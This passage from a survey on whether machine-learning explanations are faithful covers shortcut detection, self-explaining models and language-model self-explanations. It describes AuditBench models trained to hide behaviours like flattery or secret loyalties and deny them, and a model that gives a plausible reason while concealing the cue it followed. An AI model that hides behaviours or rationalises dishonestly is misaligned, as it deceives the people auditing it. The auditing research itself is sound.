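On a scan with a lesion and no stamp, changing C changes the output and changing S does not. The explanation "C" is therefore faithful and would pass any sound test of faithfulness. An auditor who saw only such scans would conclude that the model relies on lesions. The models in the bone-age experiment were probably similar, since the tag could identify only one of the five stages and the models needed something else to distinguish the other four.

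On a scan with neither feature, adding the stamp would change the output, so a faithful explanation could attribute part of the output to the stamp's absence. A heat map would show this as a bright patch over an empty corner, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise.

The rarer the stamp, the less likely an auditor is to see it. If 1% of scans have one, an auditor who inspects 50 random scans has a 60% chance of seeing none (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). With 200 scans, the chance is still 13%. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users of heat maps to pick inputs that contain the suspected signal and to explain the output for the class that the signal accompanies, but users can do this only if they already suspect a particular signal.

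Something similar happens in language models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models that researchers trained to have a particular quirk. One of its tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, the features were too noisy to provide much valid signal.

### Information that people cannot see

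In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion by replacing the human with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a model that relied on the signal, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

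The models classified simple shapes in two artificial image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Explainer | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
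| Influential training examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Concept extraction | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5. Heat maps scored 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes even for images that had no signal and came from classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues say these 3dshapes maps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

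They also criticise the earlier measures. They built an ideal heat map that highlights the stripe whenever it should, and a useless one made of random noise. The CCM was 0.991 for the ideal map and 0.996 for the noise. The K-SSD, which should be low for a useless map, was 0.965 for the noise. This casts doubt on the absolute SSIM values in the bone-age table. However, Adebayo and colleagues used different images, and in their setting two random pictures scored close to 0.

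The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations contain traces of a shortcut, but Adebayo and colleagues find that people mostly fail to act on them. The classifier also learned from thousands of labelled explanations of models with the same shortcut, so the shortcut was "unknown" only in that nobody described it to the classifier. An auditor could not train a classifier this way without already knowing the shortcut, because it would mean training 70 models to have it.

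The classifier may not have detected reliance on the signal, either. Training on altered images may change a network in many ways, and any consistent difference would raise the score. A useful control would be to train a third set of models on data with some other alteration and see whether the classifier misclassified them as shortcut models. A better test for auditing would be to train the classifier on squares and stripes and then test it on noise.

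### Noticing a shortcut and objecting to it

Some displays make shortcuts easier to notice. Sixt and colleagues invented two kinds of animal built from blocks. The two kinds differ in the position of their legs, and colour is a weaker clue to the class. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to a model. One group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the model's output. Another saw automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output.

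| What participants saw | All five attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted images, no explanation | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The figures are the percentages of correct answers from the 192 participants whose responses the researchers kept. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also caused false alarms, because the background changed slightly along with the relevant attributes. Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the sorted images. People who saw concepts did worse than guessing. All participants had an advantage over a real auditor, because the questions named colour as a possibility.

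People may also see evidence of a shortcut without thinking less of the model. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 participants to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

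The warning made little difference. The average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, and the difference was not significant. About 68% of participants were indifferent, 24% preferred the constant background, and only 8.5% preferred the varied one. They did care about relevant features, giving 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. They seem to have rewarded any close match or ignored the background.

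Showing people more information can make them agree more often with a model that relies on a shortcut. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts who will pass the US bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting a pass for everybody. No participant fully identified what the model used, and those who saw the fullest display, with accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with it 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others.

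Everything in the display was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out feature importance, which would have exposed the model. The experiment therefore doesn't test faithful explainers. But it suggests that faithful heat maps over bones might give similar false reassurance to an auditor who looks at the wrong images.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Recent methods try to point auditors to shortcuts they don't already suspect, in some cases by using the model's mistakes. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) studied fixed image classifiers using correctly labelled images, without any labels for possible shortcuts. They split a network's internal numbers into ten concepts. For each misclassified image, they nudged those numbers in the direction that would correct the answer and recorded which concepts appeared or disappeared. When a network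 mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the bird's features are usually present already, so the correction tends to add a water background.

On the bird photographs, the concepts flagged in this way had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. Suppressing them, without changing the network's parameters, raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by up to 17.9 percentage points, which is good evidence that the network was using them. The method worked less well on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.12, although suppression still raised accuracy by up to 10.4 points. The method also needs images on which the shortcut causes mistakes, and there are none if every sick patient in the audit data has the stamp and no healthy patient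 does.

Another approach is to have a language model guess. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for shortcuts in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never", for example, is associated with contradiction in the training data, but that doesn't show that a given model relies on it. Their system works in stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that can check any text for the pattern.
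2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second set of examples has to confirm the association.
3. Another language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly.

The third stage confirmed nine of ten patterns for a classifier based on BERT and six for one based on RoBERTa. It confirmed none for sentiment classifiers. This stage is necessary because studying the data alone would have given the same list for the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The system can find only shortcuts that a short program can detect in the text, and it works only if the edits leave everything else that matters unchanged.

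Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, give an AI agent the tools to run experiments on a vision model. The agent proposes an attribute, generates or edits images with and without it, and compares the model's scores. If its conclusion predicts the scores badly, it starts again. On 130 models deliberately built to rely on a particular attribute, the agent's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier systems that did not check themselves.

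The agent had more trouble when a model depended on two attributes. In five models that required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, it found both in 80% of cases. In five models for which either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Either attribute is also enough for a real model that uses a stamp or a lesion, so an agent might find the lesion and stop before finding the stamp.

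Accurate evidence may not help an investigator who can't use it, even if the investigator is an AI. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. Finding these behaviours is similar to finding a shortcut, though they are not shortcuts themselves. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which tried many different prompts, raised this to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Some tools produced accurate evidence on their own but did not improve the agent's results, because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

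Even a confirmed dependence on a feature may not be a flaw. The agent built by Li and colleagues found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A crosswalk could be useful context in a blurry image, but relying on it could be dangerous when somebody crosses elsewhere. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) makes the same point about diagnosis, where unusual model behaviour can reflect a valid clinical rule that seldom applies. An experiment can establish that a model uses a feature, but a radiologist is often needed to decide whether the model should use it.

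## Does training the model and the explainer together solve the problem?

A post-hoc explainer works with a model that cannot adapt to partial inputs, which partly explains the poor results on BA-2Motifs and Mutag. If the model and the explainer are trained together, the model can adapt, and this fixes some of the failures. But the explainer then helps produce the answer, so explanations can go wrong in new ways.

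### Rudin's argument and the auditor's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), which urges developers to build readable models instead. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people who receive one can't tell whether it is wrong in their case. Rudin also doubts that readable models are usually less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts have used.

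The argument works best against explainers such as LIME, which imitate the model. It is weaker against explanations that are meant to describe only part of what the model does. For example, the statement that existing debts raised an applicant's predicted risk can be true without reproducing the lender's model.

An auditor could accept Rudin's advice about which models to build and still need a post-hoc explainer for a model already in use, because a readable replacement would not show how the existing model makes its decisions.

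The self-explaining neural networks in this section also explain less than Rudin's rule list, which anyone can read in full and apply by hand. A self-explaining network is supposed to show which part of the input it used, but it doesn't show what it did with it.

### A selector and a predictor

Many self-explaining models have two components. A selector reads the whole input x and produces a mask m, and a predictor receives only what the mask keeps:

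m = selector(x)

prediction = predictor(m ⊙ x)

Joint training adjusts the model and the explainer together to reduce the prediction error, usually with a penalty on the size of the mask, which serves as the explanation. In the earlier example where the model computes A AND B, the model could learn during joint training to answer from A alone, so a mask that kept only A would work.

Lei and colleagues introduced this design for text in 2016, under the name RNP. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the design's main attraction as "certification of exclusion", meaning that input outside the mask cannot contribute to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, but the selector reads the whole input, so a word it leaves out can still affect which words it keeps.

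### How GSAT works

GSAT, the method that Miao and colleagues propose for graphs, uses random dropping instead of a limit on size:

1. A graph network computes a set of numbers for each node.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the numbers for the two end nodes and outputs a probability p.
3. GSAT keeps the edge with probability p and drops it otherwise, with a new random draw at every training step. A smooth approximation to the draw allows gradient descent to adjust p.
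4. The same graph network, with a different last layer, predicts the label from the edges that remain.

Training minimises

prediction loss + β · Σ [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The sum runs over all edges, β sets the strength of the penalty, and r is usually 0.7. Before it is multiplied by β, the penalty for an edge is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. An edge that doesn't help the prediction therefore settles near p = 0.7. Training pushes p towards 1 only if dropping the edge would hurt the prediction. The explanation is a ranking of the edges by p.

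On the two datasets where post-hoc explainers had performed poorly, GSAT's average AUC over ten runs was 98.74 (BA-2Motifs) and 99.60 (Mutag), with standard deviations of about 0.5. The best post-hoc averages were 92.54 and 62.23, with much larger spreads. The reservations about Mutag's ground truth still apply, but joint training seems to have removed most of the dependence on the random seed.

### Is the true subgraph optimal?

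Miao and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that GSAT can remove spurious correlations. Suppose every graph G contains a subgraph G* that determines the label:

Y = f(G*) + ε

Here f is invertible, so different subgraphs give different values, and ε is noise that is independent of G. The theorem states that for any β from 0 to 1, G* maximises the following quantity over all subgraphs G_S:

I(G_S; Y) − β · I(G_S; G)

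The first term rewards information about the label, and the second charges for information about the graph. The proof rewrites the quantity as

(1 − β) · I(G; Y) − (1 − β) · I(G; Y | G_S) − β · I(G; G_S | Y)

The first term is the same for every subgraph, and the other two can only lower the total. So any subgraph that makes both zero is optimal. G* makes the middle term zero because the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once G* is known.

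The proof is wrong about its last term, I(G; G* | Y). Miao and colleagues argue that this term is zero because G* = f⁻¹(Y − ε) and ε is independent of G. But G* is part of G, so G determines G*. The term therefore equals H(G* | Y), the uncertainty about the subgraph that remains when only the label is known. It is zero only if the label determines the subgraph, which noise generally prevents.

A small example shows that the error matters. Suppose each graph contains one of two equally common motifs, each motif has its own label, and noise flips 10% of the labels. The motif then carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so it scores 0.53 − β. The empty subgraph scores 0. With β = 0.6, the empty subgraph scores higher than the true one, even though the example meets every condition of the theorem (with addition modulo 2).

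The theorem does hold without noise. Spurious-Motif meets that condition because each class has one motif, which fixes the label. When the base matches the motif in 90% of training graphs, the motif scores 1.58 − 1.58β and the base scores 1.02 − 1.58β, so the motif scores about 0.57 bits higher for any β. Mutag doesn't meet the theorem's conditions even if the benchmark identifies the cause correctly, because either NO₂ or NH₂ can make a molecule count as mutagenic, so f is not invertible.

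Even the corrected theorem shows only that the true subgraph is among the best choices. A fragment of the motif that is enough to identify it would be an equally good choice, and so would the base if it matched the motif in every training graph. Miao and colleagues go further, saying that GSAT can address spurious correlation by extracting only G*.

GSAT's loss also differs from the one the theorem assumes. The theorem assumes a penalty on all information about the graph, whereas GSAT's loss adds no penalty for an edge with p = 0.7. Suppose any one of five such edges in the base is enough to reveal its type. The chance that GSAT drops all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the shortcut nearly always reaches the predictor without a penalty. RNP's guarantee about excluded inputs does not apply to GSAT, because even GSAT's lowest-ranked edges still reach the predictor most of the time.

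### A better explanation from a less accurate model

On Spurious-Motif, the versions of GSAT with the best explanations are not the ones with the best predictions. The table gives averages for GIN networks. Accuracy is in per cent (chance is 33.3), and AUC measures how well the explanations agree with the motif (chance is 50).

| Method | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | AUC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
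|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.87 | 39.04 | 38.57 | – | – | – |
| DIR | 45.49 | 41.13 | 37.61 | 78.15 | 77.68 | 49.08 |
| GSAT, trained from scratch | 52.74 | 49.12 | 44.22 | 78.45 | 74.07 | 71.97 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned from a trained model | 46.62 | 41.26 | 39.74 | 85.55 | 85.56 | 83.59 |
| GSAT with self-reflection | 53.44 | 47.90 | 43.99 | 80.33 | 79.73 | 80.49 |
| Self-reflection with fine-tuning | 54.11 | 49.16 | 42.47 | 84.41 | 84.00 | 80.07 |

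GSAT trained from scratch was more accurate than ordinary training at every level of b. Starting instead from an already trained model raised the AUC by 7 to 12 points but lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. At b = 0.9, the fine-tuned version had the highest AUC in the table but was wrong on about 60% of the test graphs. Model accuracy and agreement with the ground truth therefore remain separate quantities under joint training, even though the mask is part of the model.

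The split has several possible causes. The predictor may still use the base, since GSAT doesn't remove it. It may also be bad at recognising the motif in the larger test graphs, however well the selector finds it. The AUC may also make the ranking look better than it is. Miao and colleagues also ran GSAT on the network design that Wu and colleagues used, and only 42% to 53% of the five highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif. Deleting the base from test graphs and measuring accuracy again would help separate the first two causes, although the predictor might perform poorly on an isolated motif.

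The choice of network also matters. With PNA at b = 0.9, GSAT trained from scratch reached an AUC of 88.66, but its accuracy was 57.01%, lower than the 61.40% from ordinary training. As b increased, its AUC rose and its accuracy fell.

Miao and colleagues also tested GSAT with parts removed. Without random dropping, the AUC for GIN at b = 0.9 fell from 71.97 to 55.27. Without the penalty, it fell to 66.31, but accuracy rose from 44.22% to 49.84%. They write that performance drops in both cases, which is true of the AUC but not of accuracy. Accuracy varies by about 5.5 points between runs, so the rise is suggestive at best.

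Miao and colleagues describe the fine-tuned version as a way to interpret a pre-trained model. But fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so an auditor would see an explanation of the new model, not the original.

Wu and colleagues introduced DIR along with the benchmark and designed it to resist shortcuts. During training, it splits graphs into a selected part and a remainder, then recombines parts from different graphs, so that the selected part has to predict the label whatever it is attached to. Its AUC was as good as GSAT's at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7, but no better than random at b = 0.9. In their own comparison, Cai and colleagues take DIR's AUCs from GIN but its accuracies from the other network design, so the DIR row does not describe a single set of models.

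Cai and colleagues' self-reflection method feeds GSAT's edge weights back into its selector and multiplies the new weights by the old ones. An edge that gets 0.7 in both rounds ends at 0.49, while one that gets 0.95 twice ends at 0.90. This widens the gap between strong and weak edges, and no weight can rise. Tai and colleagues note that when self-explaining graph models process their own explanations, most of the weights that change belong to unimportant edges. This may be why the multiplication improves the ranking. When Cai and colleagues replaced the old weights with the new ones instead of multiplying the two, the gains disappeared.

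For GIN at b = 0.9, self-reflection raised the AUC by 8.5 points. Accuracy for GIN fell slightly at both b = 0.7 and b = 0.9, although Cai and colleagues say that self-reflection consistently improves it. Their other results are more favourable. With a network called LE at b = 0.7, self-reflection and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 45.84% to 57.98%. The fine-tuning rewards the selector for giving similar masks in each round. But a selector that picked the hospital stamp every time would also give similar masks, so their similarity is not evidence that the explanation is true.

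### Passing the answer through the mask

Suppose a selector may keep only one word of each film review. It could learn to keep the first word if the review is positive and the second if it is negative. The selector would then be classifying the review itself and encoding the answer in the mask, so the predictor would need only the position of the kept word. For the negative review "The superb cast cannot save this dull film", the explanation would be "superb", and the prediction would correctly be "negative".

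Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training rewards encoding the label in the choice of features. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. With 784 pixels and ten digits, for example, a mask can easily use a different pixel to encode each digit.

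L2X, a jointly trained method, kept a single pixel of each image of a handwritten digit and still classified 96.0% of the images correctly. It did this by encoding the digit in its choice of pixel. EVAL-X is a separate predictor designed to detect such encoding. It is trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Because the random masks carry no information about the digit, EVAL-X cannot learn to infer the digit from which pixels are hidden.

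| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X instead trains its predictor on randomly masked inputs and uses that predictor to train the selector, so the predictor cannot learn a code in which the selector's choice of features signals the label. ROAR would not detect such a code, because the model it retrains can learn it.

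EVAL-X may be unreliable on images with only one visible pixel, because its training images showed about 392 of their 784 pixels, give or take 14. That may account for some of L2X's fall to 11.4%. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no single pixel could identify which of ten digits an image shows with 96% accuracy. It is less clear how much of INVASE's fall is due to leakage. Like ROAR, EVAL-X measures a property of the data, not of the system that produced the explanations.

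When a selector leaks the answer to the predictor, an explanation can be faithful to the predictor but not to the whole system. The pixel L2X selects is all its predictor received, but the selector used many other pixels to choose it. An auditor who tested only the predictor would miss those other pixels.

The selector can also hide a single important feature. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day, but a selector can replace it with 0 on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm". The explanations for warm days then leave temperature out, yet the predictions are just as accurate. Ellinson and colleagues call temperature a switch feature because it affects profit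 only by being above or below the threshold.

They tested this on simulated data with 11 features, including a switch that determined which of the others affected the label. A selector that hid the switch on one side of its threshold would miss it half the time. INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X identified it in all of them. Adding the switch back to INVASE's explanations would have raised the share of important features it found to at least 99.8%, so the leak accounted for nearly all of its omissions.

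Their own method, Hide&Seek, trains both components together but replaces hidden values with random draws from each feature's distribution. A hidden temperature then looks like an ordinary temperature, so the predictor can't easily detect the replacement. Its median rate of identifying the switch was also 100%. In theory, the guarantee requires draws that preserve the correlations between features, but Hide&Seek ignores them, much as interventional Shapley values do. In the simulations, it still found the switch more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. It was less reliable on real credit card data with simulated labels. In one setting without a switch, it found 67% of the important features, compared with 100% for INVASE.

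Freezing the model prevents a predictor from learning a code, but it doesn't prevent every kind of leak. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME can also leak a label, because they explain one class at a time and give low scores to evidence against it. In their example, a patient's notes imply a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but an explanation that omits "denies" from "denies chest pain" may make the chance appear to be 80%. The model's prediction stays at 55%, whereas in a jointly trained system the mask affects the prediction.

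### Shortcuts that training creates

Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a spurious correlation in the text it selects even when the full data contain none. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews. If the selector happens to pick a full stop from 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, then 80% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews (assuming the classes are the same size). The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for continuing to pick full stops from positive reviews.

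Liu and colleagues tested whether a predictor would learn from such fragments by training a selector to keep about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. One trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little real evidence of sentiment.

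This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nothing rewarded the selector for encoding the label, and the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so the predictor may have memorised the fragments. The 58% may also be too low a measure of the evidence in the fragments, because the other predictor had not been trained on such short texts.

Their second test used an attacker, a network that picks fragments to make the predictor give the wrong answer. It might pick a full stop from a negative review to make the predictor answer "positive". The attacks usually succeeded against RNP. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give each class equal probability when it received the attacker's fragments, and the success rate fell to about 50%. An attacker could also succeed by picking a genuine compliment from a negative review, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the predictor relied on punctuation.

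The defence improved agreement with human annotations in all nine comparisons with RNP on beer reviews, raising F1 by up to 9 points. This agreement measures plausibility, and each text result comes from a single seed. On BA-2Motifs, the defence raised the average F1 for the motif from 36.4 to 40.0 and left accuracy unchanged at 95.2%. A self-explaining model can evidently be accurate on that dataset while selecting mostly the wrong edges.

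When the data do contain a shortcut, rewarding the selector for information about the label can lead it to select the shortcut. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, propose judging a selection by how much removing it changes the prediction made from the rest of the input. In the toy case, removing the stamp S changes nothing for an ideal predictor, because the lesion C still determines the label. Removing C leaves only S, which predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. The new criterion therefore scores S no higher than noise. It improved overlap with human annotations by up to 10.4 percentage points over recent competitors. If S matched C in every case, however, removing either would change nothing, and the criterion could not identify the cause.

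### Are self-explaining models faithful?

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of self-explaining graph models with random subgraphs of the same size. The models included GISST, which learns to select a small subgraph, and ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, which compare the input with learned prototypes representing typical patterns for each class. The study did not include GSAT. The table gives some of the results, measured with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' unfaithfulness score, where 0 is best. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

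| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness, model's explanation | Unfaithfulness, random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 87% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 86% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| BA-2Motifs | GISST | 98% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Mutag (188 molecules) | ProtGNN | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PIGNN+P classified BA-2Motifs perfectly, but its explanations preserved the output less well than random subgraphs did. Removing its explanations changed whether the prediction was correct only 1% of the time, compared with 50% for random subgraphs. ProtGNN's perfect score on Mutag means little, since random subgraphs got the same score.

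Some of the failures may come from translating the explanations into subgraphs. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype model's explanation may be faithful to the prototypes, but not after someone converts it into nodes and edges. The score also has the usual problem with strange inputs. Still, a user who sees only the subgraph has no guarantee that it is faithful.

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analyse the training objectives of GISST and GSAT, assuming that the model is always right, that the predictor would also classify any fragment correctly, and that the selector makes all-or-nothing choices. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest when the explanation is the smallest subgraph that still gives the same label. GraphMask's designers described the same tendency in post-hoc explainers and called it hindsight bias,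 so joint training does not remove it.

If a model answers "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge, any single edge of a triangle is a smallest explanation for its answer. Removing that edge leaves two others, so the answer stays "yes" and the edge isn't necessary at all. Azzolin and colleagues measure faithfulness by combining sufficiency with necessity, so this explanation gets 0. A second model answers "yes" only if every node has an edge. Its smallest explanations for the triangle are the same single edges, so a user can't tell from the explanations which of the two models is in use.

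The second model also shows that a smallest explanation can be unhelpful. Given two connected nodes and one isolated node, it outputs "no" because of the isolated node. But it also outputs "no" when given just one of the connected nodes, so by this standard that node is an equally good explanation.

The result is more favourable for tasks where the label depends on whether a motif is present. The smallest explanation of a "yes" is then a copy of the motif, or something just as sufficient, and adding back any other part of the graph cannot change the answer. Azzolin and colleagues see this as support for using self-explaining models on such tasks. But if a molecule contains two copies of a harmful group, the explanation needs to include only one of them. If a chemist removed that copy to make the molecule safe, the model's prediction would not change.

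## Does the distinction hold when explanations are written in words?

Heat maps and masks highlight parts of an input. An explanation in words can also give a reason, such as "I chose this answer because the patient has a fever". There are two different ways to produce such an explanation.

One way to get an explanation in words is to ask a language model why it gave an answer. Its self-explanation is post-hoc in the sense that the model's parameters stay fixed and the text comes too late to affect the answer. But there is no separate explainer. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and its answer is part of the input when it writes the explanation. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, differs because it can change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that even asking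 for an explanation may influence the decision.

The other way is to train a second system to translate the model's internal numbers into English. Training changes only the second system's parameters, and the text never reaches the model. This is post-hoc in the same sense as PGExplainer, which also trains one network to explain another.

### A model that explains its own answer

Suppose a language model has to name the main gas in the atmosphere of Mars: (A) nitrogen, (B) oxygen, (C) carbon dioxide or (D) methane. It answers A, which is wrong. Someone then adds to the question that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. When asked why, it writes that the atmosphere of Mars is about 95% carbon dioxide.

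That is the right reason for choosing C. Anyone rating the explanation for plausibility would rate it highly, and it would match a rationale written by a person. But it doesn't mention the note, and the model would have answered A without the note.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the way developers train language models favours explanations like this one. The models learn what a good explanation sounds like from huge amounts of human writing. Further training on human feedback rewards responses people approve of. Neither kind of training compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. This argument about incentives doesn't show that most self-explanations are false, since a model may reach its answer for the same reason a person would give.

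Agarwal and colleagues also give an example in which a model's reason is clearly suspect. Asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence, the model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options swapped places, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins.

### Changing the input

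A counterfactual test works out what an explanation predicts about a changed input, then runs the model on that input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests for odd behaviour that language models show in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that it returned 2 to 9. The investigation went roughly as follows:

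1. The system ran the original prompt 30 times, and Gemma made the mistake 26 times.
2. An AI investigator proposed that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma into reading the two numbers as the ends of a range.
3. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake.
4. The investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", left the arithmetic alone and ran the prompt another 30 times. Gemma made the mistake once.

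If Gemma had simply misunderstood the rounding, the mistake should have survived the new names.

The same kind of test shows that the explanation about Mars is flawed. When the professor's note is deleted, the model changes its answer back to A, which a reader wouldn't expect from the explanation about carbon dioxide. Moving the note to D is even more informative. If the model then answers "methane", it follows the note whichever option the note favors, and its knowledge of Mars isn't needed to explain the earlier answer. If the model doesn't answer "methane", the note probably worked only in combination with something the model knew, and the explanation was incomplete rather than wholly false.

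Language models can change their answers after trivial rewording, and *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests handle this badly. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by running each version of a prompt many times. They count an edit as having an effect only if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. They also filter out unstable behaviour, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a minor edit.

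Another group of tests, which Lanham and colleagues introduced for chains of thought, cuts the written reasoning short or inserts mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. These tests don't suit a self-explanation written after the answer, because it can't have influenced the answer but may still correctly describe how the model reached it.

### Looking inside the model

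Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, test whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal states. Their method uses activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a question, and the researchers record the probability of its answer.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct. The probability of the original answer should fall.
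3. In the patched run, they use the corrupted question again but copy in the clean run's numbers at one word and one layer. The more the probability of the original answer recovers, the more that place contributes to it.
4. They repeat the third step across words and layers, which gives a grid of effects on the answer.
5. They make a second grid in the same way for the words of the explanation.
6. The score is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which is 1 when their patterns match exactly.

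Suppose three places have effects of 0.6, 0.1 and 0 on the answer. If their effects on the explanation are 0.06, 0.01 and 0, the score is 1, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the effects. If their effects on the explanation are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the score is about 0.03.

Yeo and colleagues applied the test to six versions of Gemma 2, using 100 questions per task. The table shows the scores for commonsense questions, multiplied by 100, beside those from an earlier test that compares the answer's Shapley values with the explanation's.

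| Model size (parameters) | Patching, basic model | Patching, chat model | Shapley test, basic model | Shapley test, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 13 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| 9 billion | 18 | 39 | 35 | 89 |
| 27 billion | 34 | 37 | 40 | 15 |

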